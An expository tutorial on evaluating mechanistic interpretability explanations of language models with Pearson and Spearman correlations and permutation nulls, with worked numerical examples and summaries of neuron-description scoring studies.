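# Testing mechanistic explanations of model behaviour with Pearson and Spearman correlation and shuffle nulls

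## How a mechanistic explanation becomes a correlation test

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by describing the computations inside them. A neural network takes an input in numerical form, such as an image or a text, and turns it into a prediction through many simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the form of those steps, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions or billions of constants in them, called parameters, so nobody has written down why the network gives the answers it gives. A common way to check a proposed explanation is to turn it into numbers, collect corresponding numbers from the network, and correlate the two sets.

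Most of the networks in this literature are language models, which take text and give a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is any number the network computes between input and output. Activations change with the input, while the network's parameters stay fixed. A layer is one stage of the computation, and a transformer, the design behind most current language models, stacks many layers. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting each earlier token separately. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "this text is in French". A feature usually spreads over many neurons (the network's individual units), because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

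A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to one possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The subtracted term is the same for all tokens, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. That makes the logit difference a convenient measure of how strongly a model prefers one continuation to another.

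An explanation is mechanistic when it refers to these internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, features and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation must name real parts of the model, trace a causal chain through them without gaps, and be falsifiable. A standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Brown" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the earlier "Brown" and makes "Brown" a likelier continuation.

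A mechanistic explanation starts out as a guess, however plausible it sounds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers in the field for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. They propose testing whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour.

### Two lists of numbers

To put the induction head to that test, a researcher could take n prompts in which a name has already occurred and record two numbers for each. The first is the mechanism score, the number that the proposed mechanism assigns to this prompt as its prediction; here it is the attention weight on the earlier name. The second is the model output, the measured quantity that needs explaining; here it is the logit of the repeated name minus the logit of some other name. Five invented prompts might give these values:

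| Prompt | Mechanism score (attention weight on the earlier "Brown") | Model output (logit of "Brown" minus logit of "Smith") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 3.0 |

The two columns mostly rise together, but prompts 2 and 3 are out of order. The Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation (ρ) measures how consistently one column rises with the other. Both range from -1 to 1. Both use only the numbers themselves, not where they came from, so whether the result is evidence about a mechanism depends entirely on how the researcher built the columns.

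*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) rewrites the scoring methods of 19 studies in this two-list form. The studies judge verbal descriptions of single units, such as "fires on pets". One list holds the unit's activation on each input, and the other holds the degree to which the described concept is present in that input. The second list can come from human raters, labelled data or another model. In 2023, for example, Bills and colleagues gave a language model a neuron's description, had it guess the neuron's activation on each token, and correlated the guesses with the real activations.

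Correlation is one way to compare the lists, and some popular alternatives do worse. Many researchers show raters only the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits. For example, a neuron might fire on the dogs and the cat in a set of six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" would both get a perfect score, because the raters never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tried 18 metrics on descriptions deliberately made too narrow or too broad, to see whether the score fell as it should. Pearson correlation was one of five that passed. Scores did not pass reliably when computed on a biased sample of a neuron's most activating inputs plus some random ones, though several well-known studies had computed their correlations on such samples.

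### Choosing the rows, the output and the moment

A row of the table can be a prompt, a single token, a component such as an attention head, a task, or an entire model. The same idea about a network becomes a different claim depending on what each row represents.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt together with one completion as its data point. The mechanism score comes from a probe, a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The model output is a judge's rating, from 0 to 3, of how openly the completion expresses suspicion of being in a test. The Spearman correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for all six models, so the internal signal, as measured by this probe, ranks the completions only weakly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) uses a whole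 language model as its data point. The mechanism score measures how far a model shares its internal representations between languages, and the output measures how well its abilities transfer between them. A high correlation would mean that models with more sharing transfer better, but it would not imply that any one model handles sentences with more sharing better.

If each row is a component, the mechanism score might be the importance that an explanation gives to each head, and the output might be the change in the model's answer when the researcher intervenes by switching that head off. Barez and colleagues list agreement between such scores and the effects of interventions among their criteria for judging claims about circuits, the networks of components behind a behaviour. The choice of row also determines how much evidence the table contains. Tokens from the same prompt resemble one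 another, so a thousand tokens from ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten rows.

The second choice is which output to measure. Many tests of neuron descriptions measure only the neuron's own activation. Oikarinen and colleagues state that such a test concerns which inputs excite the neuron, and even a perfect correlation would not show what the rest of the network does with the activation. Probes have a similar limitation, since Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Testing a claim about behaviour requires a behavioural output, such as a logit difference or a rating of the finished text.

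A good correlation is evidence for the explanation if the researcher wrote down the formula for the mechanism score before seeing any outputs, because the result could have come out badly. If the researcher tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted, some of the agreement comes from that selection. The usual remedy is to test on fresh data, and Oikarinen and colleagues ask that the inputs used to evaluate a description not overlap with those used to generate it.

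### An example: simple predictors and 1,418 model checkpoints

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses a two-list comparison on a very large scale to study how much of a language model's next-word prediction a few crude rules can account for, and how that changes during training.

Each data point was one word in its sentence, picked at random from the fifth position onward. The sentences were in English and came from a web corpus, excluding any that occurred in the models' training data. There were 77,999 words for the main analysis, 39,474 for validation and 40,980 for a test set. Because every word came from a different sentence, the data points avoid the near-duplication found among tokens from one prompt.

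The first kind of mechanism score was n-gram log-probability. The 3-gram probability of "tea" after "cup of" is the fraction of occurrences of "cup of" in a corpus that are followed by "tea"; the 1-gram, or unigram, probability is the word's relative frequency. Michaelov and colleagues computed n-gram log-probabilities for n from 1 to 5, using counts from each model's training corpus. The second kind was similarity in meaning, measured as the cosine of the angle between a word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. The vectors came from published word embeddings, which place related words close together. The model output was the log-probability that the language model gave to the word.

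They repeated this for 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular steps of its training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and came from three architectures: transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). In all the models, log-probabilities correlated best with word frequency early in training, then with 2-gram probability, then with 3-gram, and so on, while the correlations with the lower orders declined. The decline was steeper in larger models.

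Similarity scores from embeddings built on the Common Crawl web archive correlated more strongly with the models than scores from embeddings built on Wikipedia. But the Common Crawl scores also correlated more strongly with word frequency (0.67 to 0.69, against 0.34 to 0.35 for Wikipedia), and their correlation with the models peaked at about the same time as frequency's did. Word frequency could therefore explain much of their apparent success. In a second experiment, the team fitted a regression with unigram probability, 5-gram probability and similarity as joint predictors, to estimate what each contributes with the others held constant. Similarity still made a separate contribution, and most of the difference between the two sets of embeddings disappeared.

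At its best, the regression explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. The abstract leads with the 98 per cent figure, but the peak comes early in training, when the models do little more than reproduce word frequencies. The fit then drops sharply, though after the first few dozen training steps (up to 128 in the smallest model) it stays above half of the variance for every model. It hardly changes on the validation words, so overfitting does not explain the fit.

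This tests a statistical explanation, not a mechanistic one in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. They distinguish causal explanations from statistical ones, where knowing X only changes the probability of Y. They also distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as the model from those that match its internal steps. Corpus counts and word embeddings lie outside the network and don't identify any part of it, and Michaelov and colleagues state that there is no direct evidence so far that similarity plays a causal role in the predictions. They established a very stable regularity in behaviour.

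The distinction matters because models that compute log-probabilities by different means can still produce similar ones. From training step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained side by side for the checkpoint study correlated with one another at 0.93 or more. If a score based on attention heads correlated at 0.9 with the transformer's list, it would have to correlate at roughly 0.68 or more with the list from Mamba, which has no attention heads. A mechanistic version of the test would take its scores from inside the model. In 2024, Voita and colleagues reported neurons dedicated to particular n-grams. In 2025, Chang and Bergen reported circuits for 2-grams in the Pythia transformers, which are among the models in the checkpoint study. The activations of these neurons and circuits could replace the corpus counts in the first list.

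### Null hypothesis, p-value and effect size

Two unrelated lists of numbers will almost never have a correlation of exactly zero, so a researcher needs to know how much correlation to expect by chance. The null hypothesis is that mechanism scores and model outputs are not associated, and that any correlation in the sample is due to which data points happened to enter it. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add a condition that textbooks tend to omit, which is that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis after seeing its result. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if all of these assumptions were correct. The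 null hypothesis may be false, another assumption may be violated, or the random error may be large, and the p-value alone can't show which.

A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and methodology instructors, and found misunderstandings in every group. One common misunderstanding was reading p as the probability of a hypothesis.

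The effect size is the strength of the association, which r or ρ measures directly in a correlation test. The p-value also depends on the number of data points, so a weak correlation can have a smaller p-value than a strong one. Over 77,999 independent data points, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.005 by the usual formula, although the mechanism score accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variance in the output. Over five data points, a correlation of 0.8 has a p-value of about 0.10.

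The first question about a correlation between a mechanism score and a model output is whether the agreement is more than chance, and in a sample as large as that of Michaelov and colleagues it is the easiest to answer. It is harder to tell whether the agreement has another source. The Common Crawl similarities would have passed any test against chance, even though much of their correlation came from word frequency. A third question is whether the agreement holds on every task. All of those words came from ordinary English web sentences, and a single coefficient covers them all. That coefficient could be high because a rule works very well for common words like "of" and "the", even if the same rule fails for rare technical terms.

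## How Pearson and Spearman correlations are computed, and when they disagree

The Pearson correlation treats each value as a distance from the average of its own list. Let x₁ to xₙ be the mechanism scores, y₁ to yₙ the model outputs, and x̄ and ȳ the two means. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

A prompt raises the numerator when its score and output are both above or both below their averages, and lowers it when one is above and the other is below. Dividing by the denominator keeps the correlation between −1 and 1.

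In the five-prompt "Mrs Brown" table, the mean attention weight is 0.50 and the mean logit difference is 1.52. Prompt 1 is 0.40 below the first mean and 1.32 below the second, so it adds 0.40 × 1.32 = 0.528 to the numerator of Pearson's r. The total over all five prompts is 1.38. The squared distances from the mean sum to 0.40 for the attention weights and 5.268 for the logit differences, so r = 1.38 / √(0.40 × 5.268) = 0.95.

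For the Spearman correlation, a researcher first replaces every value with its rank in its own list, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and then applies the same formula to the ranks. If no two values in a list are equal, there is a shortcut:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a data point's two ranks. The attention weights have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the logit differences have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Only prompts 2 and 3 differ, by one rank each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

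Equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If prompts 2 and 3 both had a logit difference of 0.9, they would occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each would get 2.5. Ties are common in work on neural networks because many neurons output exactly zero on most inputs, and a judge who rates texts from 0 to 3 can produce only four different values.

The shortcut formula is inaccurate when there are many ties. Suppose a neuron fires on one input out of ten, and its description predicts that it fires on a different one. The lists of actual and predicted activations each contain one 1 and nine 0s. In each list, the 0s share rank 5 and the 1 gets rank 10. The full formula gives ρ = −0.11, a sensible value for a wrong prediction, but the shortcut gives 0.70.

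### What each coefficient ignores

Adding a constant to either list, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. This is convenient because an attention weight and a logit have different units. But r therefore does not measure whether the predictions have the right size. A mechanism that predicts logit differences ten times too small can still have r = 1.

Transforming either variable nonlinearly changes r. Suppose a mechanism score exactly equals the logit difference between two tokens on five prompts, with values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so r = 1. A researcher might instead measure the probability of the first token given that the model picks one of the two. For a logit difference of d, this probability is 1/(1 + e^−d), so the five values are 0.50, 0.88, 0.98, 0.998 and 0.9997. The last three are nearly equal because the probability levels off near 1, and r drops to 0.83 although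 the mechanism explains the model's choices as well as before.

The Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases. It doesn't change under any transformation that preserves order, so converting logits to probabilities leaves ρ the same if the same increasing function is used for every prompt. But a token's probability over the whole vocabulary also depends on all the other logits in that prompt, so replacing the token's logit with this probability can reorder the prompts and change ρ.

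Spearman correlation gains this invariance by discarding all information about the distance between values. A step from rank 4 to rank 5 counts the same whether the outputs differ by ten logits or by a rounding error.

### Two examples with opposite results

Here are two invented sets of eight prompts. In both, each value up to 8 is its own rank, and 30 has rank 8.

| Prompt | Example A: score | Example A: output | Example B: score | Example B: output |
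|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 30 |

In Example A the outputs rise steadily with the scores, apart from swaps between neighbours. Each prompt's two ranks differ by one, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. For Pearson, the numerator is 93 and the sums of squares are 42 and 619.5, so r = 93/√(42 × 619.5) = 0.58. Pearson is low because prompt 7's output of 30 accounts for 84 per cent of the outputs' sum of squares, and no straight line can fit both that point and the other seven. If that output were 8 instead of 30, r would also be 0.90.

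In Example B, the first seven prompts show no useful pattern, and prompt 8 is extreme in both lists. Pearson's r is 585.5/619.5 = 0.95, while Σd² = 68 gives Spearman's ρ = 1 − 408/504 = 0.19. Without prompt 8, both coefficients are −0.21, so the positive correlation comes entirely from that prompt.

Common advice is to compute both coefficients and investigate if they differ a lot. When ρ is much higher than r, the mechanism score has the right order but the relationship isn't a straight line. The cause may be an outlier in one list (as in Example A), a curve, or saturation (as in the probability example). A scatter plot usually shows which. Measuring logits instead of probabilities may fix saturation, but the new choice needs a test on fresh prompts.

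When r is much higher than ρ, a few extreme points produce most of the correlation. One can check this by leaving out one point at a time and seeing whether r stays high. The two coefficients can also agree but both miss a relationship. If the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the outputs are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, the scores determine the outputs completely, yet r and ρ are both zero.

One extreme value can badly distort r but barely changes ρ. Even so, research on neuron descriptions gives a good reason not to trust Spearman automatically when the two disagree.

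### Scoring neuron descriptions by correlation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made correlation a standard score in this area. The researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) recounts the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation based on them. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then guessed the neuron's activations on some evaluation texts, given only the explanation and those texts. The score was the Pearson correlation between the guessed and real activations. The simulator could answer on a scale from 0 to 10 because Pearson's r doesn't depend on units.

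Bills and colleagues judged the correlation a reasonable proxy for an intervention that took too much compute to run on every neuron. In the intervention, they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the activations with their average.

OpenAI, in an announcement of the same name, reported explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, and said the vast majority scored poorly. The method is still used despite these low scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores explanations of language-model neurons by the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out data, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does something similar for image models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead scored explanations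 of features with the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks.

### Eighteen metrics and two label tests

Oikarinen and colleagues compared these choices. Both of their label tests start from a concept that describes a neuron correctly, with a label of 1 on every input that contains the concept and 0 on the rest. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, as if the description were too narrow, like "dog" for the pet neuron. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has doubled, as if the description were too broad, like "animal".

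A metric succeeds on a neuron if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. To pass overall, it must succeed on more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from image classifiers, a bird-recognition model and two sizes of GPT-2.

A separate test used units whose function the researchers knew in advance, mostly from the final layer, where training assigns each unit to one class or one token. They scored every pairing of unit and description and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every correct pair outscores every wrong one and close to 0 for random guessing.

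| Metric | Missing labels: success on real neurons | Extra labels: success on real neurons | Units of known function: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, used as a metric for one neuron | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union (overlap of active and labelled inputs) | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
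| Recall (share of strongly activating inputs that have the concept) | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Pearson, half the inputs from the top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman, half the inputs from the top activations | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 |

Only the first five metrics in the table passed. Pearson had the best average on the units of known function, and Spearman had the worst of all the metrics tried. Cosine similarity comes close to Pearson because r is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's mean. Because cosine similarity skips that subtraction, its performance collapsed when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in the bird model, while Pearson's stayed exactly the same.

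They caution that passing the label tests is only a minimum requirement for a metric, and that final-layer units may differ from the hidden units researchers usually want to explain.

### Why ranks fail on neurons that rarely fire

Most neurons are inactive, or nearly so, on most inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and meaningless values between 0 and 0.1 on the other 990. A description predicts 10 on exactly those 10 inputs and, on the rest, equally small values unrelated to the real ones. For practical purposes this description is perfect, and Pearson's r is above 0.99.

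The expected value of ρ is only about 0.03, because ranking spreads the 990 idle inputs over 990 ranks even though the differences among them are meaningless, and the ten inputs that matter make up just 1% of the list. In general, if the neuron fires on a share p of the inputs and the description gets all of those right but nothing else, the expected ρ is about 3p(1 − p). That is 0.75 for a neuron that fires on half the inputs and 0.003 for one that fires on one in a thousand.

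The results on real neurons fit this. Each ImageNet class covers about 0.1 per cent of the images, and Spearman did badly on both label tests there. The bird collection includes only concepts that appear in at least 5 per cent of its images. On the two bird models, Spearman succeeded on every neuron in the missing-labels test and on 88 to 91 per cent of neurons in the extra-labels test.

Spearman's ρ depends on how ties are ranked. If the 990 idle values in the example were exactly zero in both lists, they would share one average rank, and ρ would be 1 instead of 0.03. When each list contains only two distinct values, average ranks make ρ and r identical. Yet the two coefficients differ in the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, which use such lists. For a concept present on 1 per cent of inputs, erasing half the labels lowers the rescaled Pearson score by 0.147 and the Spearman score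 by 0.008. Their code must have handled ties in some other way, perhaps by giving equal values different ranks in arbitrary order.

This also casts doubt on the 64 and 49 per cent figures, because the true labels in those tests are only 0 or 1. A result on ImageNet suggests that the effect is large. When classes are equally common, Spearman with average ranks would order the descriptions the same way as a simpler metric, the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image from outside the class. On the final-layer units, the simpler metric reached an AUPRC of 0.94, while Spearman as computed reached 0.002.

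Spearman still did much worse than Pearson in another run, where ties should have been rare because the labels came from SigLIP, a model that gives each image a graded score for how well it matches a text. Spearman's AUPRC was 0.02, and Pearson's was 0.97. The idle majority is a real problem for Spearman when both lists contain graded values. When one list contains mostly identical values, the result depends heavily on how the software ranks them, and a paper that reports ρ for such data should state the ranking method.

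A rarely firing neuron with a good description therefore looks like Example B, with a high r and a ρ near zero. The high r is correct for the neuron, but in Example B it was an accident of one prompt. Dropping one input at a time distinguishes the two cases. r stays above 0.99 without any one of the neuron's ten active inputs, whereas dropping prompt 8 in Example B removes the correlation. If the mechanism is real, newly collected inputs that fire the neuron should also get high predictions.

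### Sampling from the strongest activations

Rare firing is a problem for Pearson too, because a small random sample of texts may contain no activations, leaving nothing to correlate. This is one reason Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most, a method called top-and-random sampling.

Pearson fails the extra-labels test because of the mixture of inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the 0.2 per cent with the highest activations and 25 random ones. A description that is too broad is wrong on inputs where the neuron has low activation, so only the 25 random inputs can reveal the error. If the false labels cover 1 per cent of the dataset, the chance that at least one of them falls among 25 random inputs is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is 2.5 per cent. In their simulations, Pearson detected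 the extra labels in 22.6 and 2.7 per cent of cases, almost exactly these figures. In the other cases, the sample contained no input that could distinguish the correct description from the broad one.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this kind of work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" fits every top-activating text. Showing that it is too broad requires texts with "stop" in other contexts, and a couple of dozen random texts may well contain none.

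High scores on such samples have proved misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the top 0.6 per cent of neurons by GPT-4's own scores. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 when treated as predictions of when the neuron fires. Oversampling the top activations can account for the low precision, since it hides false alarms. It accounts less well for the recall, which suggests that the explanations also missed part of what the neurons respond to.

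Top-and-random sampling raises Spearman from 0.09 to 0.34 on units of known function, presumably because inputs that leave a unit idle no longer dominate the ranks. This is still far below Pearson on an unbiased sample.

Researchers can keep the efficiency of oversampling if they correct for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) choose inputs more often when they are likely to contribute a lot to r. They estimate this contribution from the neuron's activation and SigLIP's prediction of whether the concept is present. They then weight each chosen input by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection, so an input that was 50 times more likely to be chosen than under uniform sampling counts one fiftieth as much. The corrected estimate needed about one thirtieth as many labels as uniform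 sampling for a similar error. Labelling the whole dataset for one neuron and one description costs around $600.

The same work shows that labelling errors can greatly lower a Pearson correlation when a concept is rare. Crowd workers got about 13 per cent of the labels wrong. If a concept is present on one input in a thousand and workers make random errors at that rate, false positives outnumber true positives by about 150 to 1. A perfect description would then have a correlation of about 0.07 with the neuron instead of 1. To correct for this, the team collects several ratings per input and combines them using Bayes' rule, with a prior that the concept is rare.

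### Problems that remain with Pearson scores

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, December 2026) used the original OpenAI data to test how much of a score can come from the way the evaluation set was built. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulator had a mean r of 0.160. A predictor that assigned each text's true average activation to all its tokens had a mean r of 0.288, even though it had no explanation and no information about which tokens mattered. It isn't a usable method, because it needs the real activations, but it shows how high the correlation can be on a mixture of top and random texts merely from telling active texts from random ones. Even a rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top texts, which come first in each file, and 0 everywhere else reached 0.227.

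The choice of coefficient also affected which simulator looked better. Chen ran a commercial model called Jev, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev's average Pearson correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and Jev scored higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 had the slightly higher average Spearman correlation, 0.083 compared with 0.074, but that difference is within the range of chance. About three quarters of Jev's lead in Pearson correlation came from differences between whole texts, and a quarter came from picking out the right tokens within them. All four averages are low, and we can't tell from these data which model reads explanations better.

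Pearson scores for single features can also be very unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, then rescored them on a new random draw of example texts. It measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For Pearson simulation scores, this correlation was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. When the texts stayed the same and only the explanations were reworded, the correlation rose to 0.86 and 0.93.

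The instability therefore came from the texts, probably because a few large activations strongly influence r. Metrics based on a model's classification of whole texts or marked tokens were also unreliable under new draws, with values between 0.07 and 0.35. Averages over many features hid the problem. The mean simulation score in the smaller model stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different collections of text.

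## How shuffling produces a p-value and a z-score

Two unrelated lists of five normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. With lists of 5,000 numbers, this almost never happens. A shuffle null uses the researcher's own numbers to show how large a correlation would arise by chance alone.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the statistic, for example r, on the real pairs of mechanism scores and model outputs.
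2. Hold the mechanism scores in place and put the outputs in a random order.
3. Compute the same statistic on the new pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled values. These form the shuffle null.
5. Count how many shuffled values are at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling keeps every value in both lists, including the outliers, and changes only how the values are paired. If the scores and outputs are independent, the real pairing is one of many equally likely ones, so its correlation should be typical of the shuffled correlations. This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Tokens from the same prompt usually violate this condition (see "When data points are not independent").

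The idea goes back to a tea-tasting experiment in Ronald Fisher's 1935 book *The Design of Experiments* (retold in *Randomization Inference*, Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague of Fisher's claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70.

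### A case small enough to list

Four prompts with no ties have 4! = 24 possible orderings, few enough to list them all. For the Spearman correlation they give the following null:

| ρ | Orderings with this value | Share of orderings at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4/24 = 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5/24 = 0.208 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 9/24 = 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 11/24 = 0.458 |
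| 0.0 | 2 | 13/24 = 0.542 |
| below 0 | 11 | 1 |

The right-hand column is the one-sided p-value. Even a mechanism that ranks all four prompts perfectly has p = 0.042, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking raises this to 0.167. A one-sided test is appropriate if the researcher predicted the direction of the correlation in advance. Otherwise the statistic should be the absolute value of ρ, which gives the perfect ranking p = 2/24 = 0.083 because the reverse order counts too.

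The five "Mrs Brown" prompts have 120 orderings. Their Spearman correlation was 0.90, and five orderings give a value at least that high, so p = 5/120 = 0.042. Their Pearson correlation was 0.95, and only two orderings give a value at least that high, so p = 2/120 = 0.017. The p-values differ because four orderings tie at ρ = 0.90 but have different values of Pearson's r. Swapping prompts 2 and 3 changes r only slightly because their outputs, 1.1 and 0.9, are close.

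### Why the observed pairing counts as one of the shuffles

Twelve prompts already have 479 million orderings, so in practice researchers draw K of them at random. If b of the shuffled values are at or above the observed value, the permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the observed pairing. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values. It ranks highest with probability 1/(K + 1), so this is the smallest p-value the procedure can justify. With 99 shuffles, the minimum is 0.01.

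*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the observed pairing and using b/K as the p-value produces too many false positives, even though b/K is an unbiased estimate of the share of all orderings that reach the observed value. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects a true null hypothesis whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time. The paper's larger example is a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. A test of 30,000 neurons would have the same problem.

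With the correct formula, the test is still valid when K, the number of shuffles, is small, but it is less able to detect a real association and its p-value is noisier. For a true p-value of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999.

Random shuffles can repeat each other and even reproduce the original pairing, so the formula gives slightly too large a p-value when few orderings exist. Phipson and Smyth compare two groups of five, which have 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact p-value is 0.0080. With four prompts in perfect order, p stays near 1/24 even when K is large. At K = 9,999, about 417 shuffles will recreate that order.

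For *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weights a language model's errors by their seriousness, the researchers compared human and language-model ratings of how serious an error's consequences would be. They ran 9,999 shuffles, moving scores only within groups of similar records. No shuffle reached the observed Spearman correlation, so p = 1/10,000, the minimum possible with that many shuffles. This minimum depends on the number of shuffles, K, and the same data with 999 shuffles would most likely have given p = 0.001.

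### Which sets of shuffles are valid

A researcher may want to use only some of the possible orderings, to save computation or to preserve structure in the data. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is valid. It was already known that the ordinary p-value is valid if the shuffles are drawn uniformly from all n! orderings or from a subgroup of them. A subgroup is a set of reorderings that includes leaving everything in place, the reordering that undoes each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. For example, all reorderings that move values only within a prompt form a subgroup.

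An arbitrary set of reorderings can give an invalid p-value, as their example with four independent values from the same normal distribution shows. The statistic is the sum of the first two values. The set has three members: leave everything in place, swap 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or swap 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both swaps put the last two values in front, so when the first two values have the larger sum, neither swap reaches the observed statistic and p = 1/3. This happens half the time, but a valid p-value would be 1/3 or lower at most a third of the time. Adding the reordering that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 completes a subgroup. This reordering leaves the sum unchanged, so the lowest p-value becomes 2/4, which is correct for an event that happens half the time.

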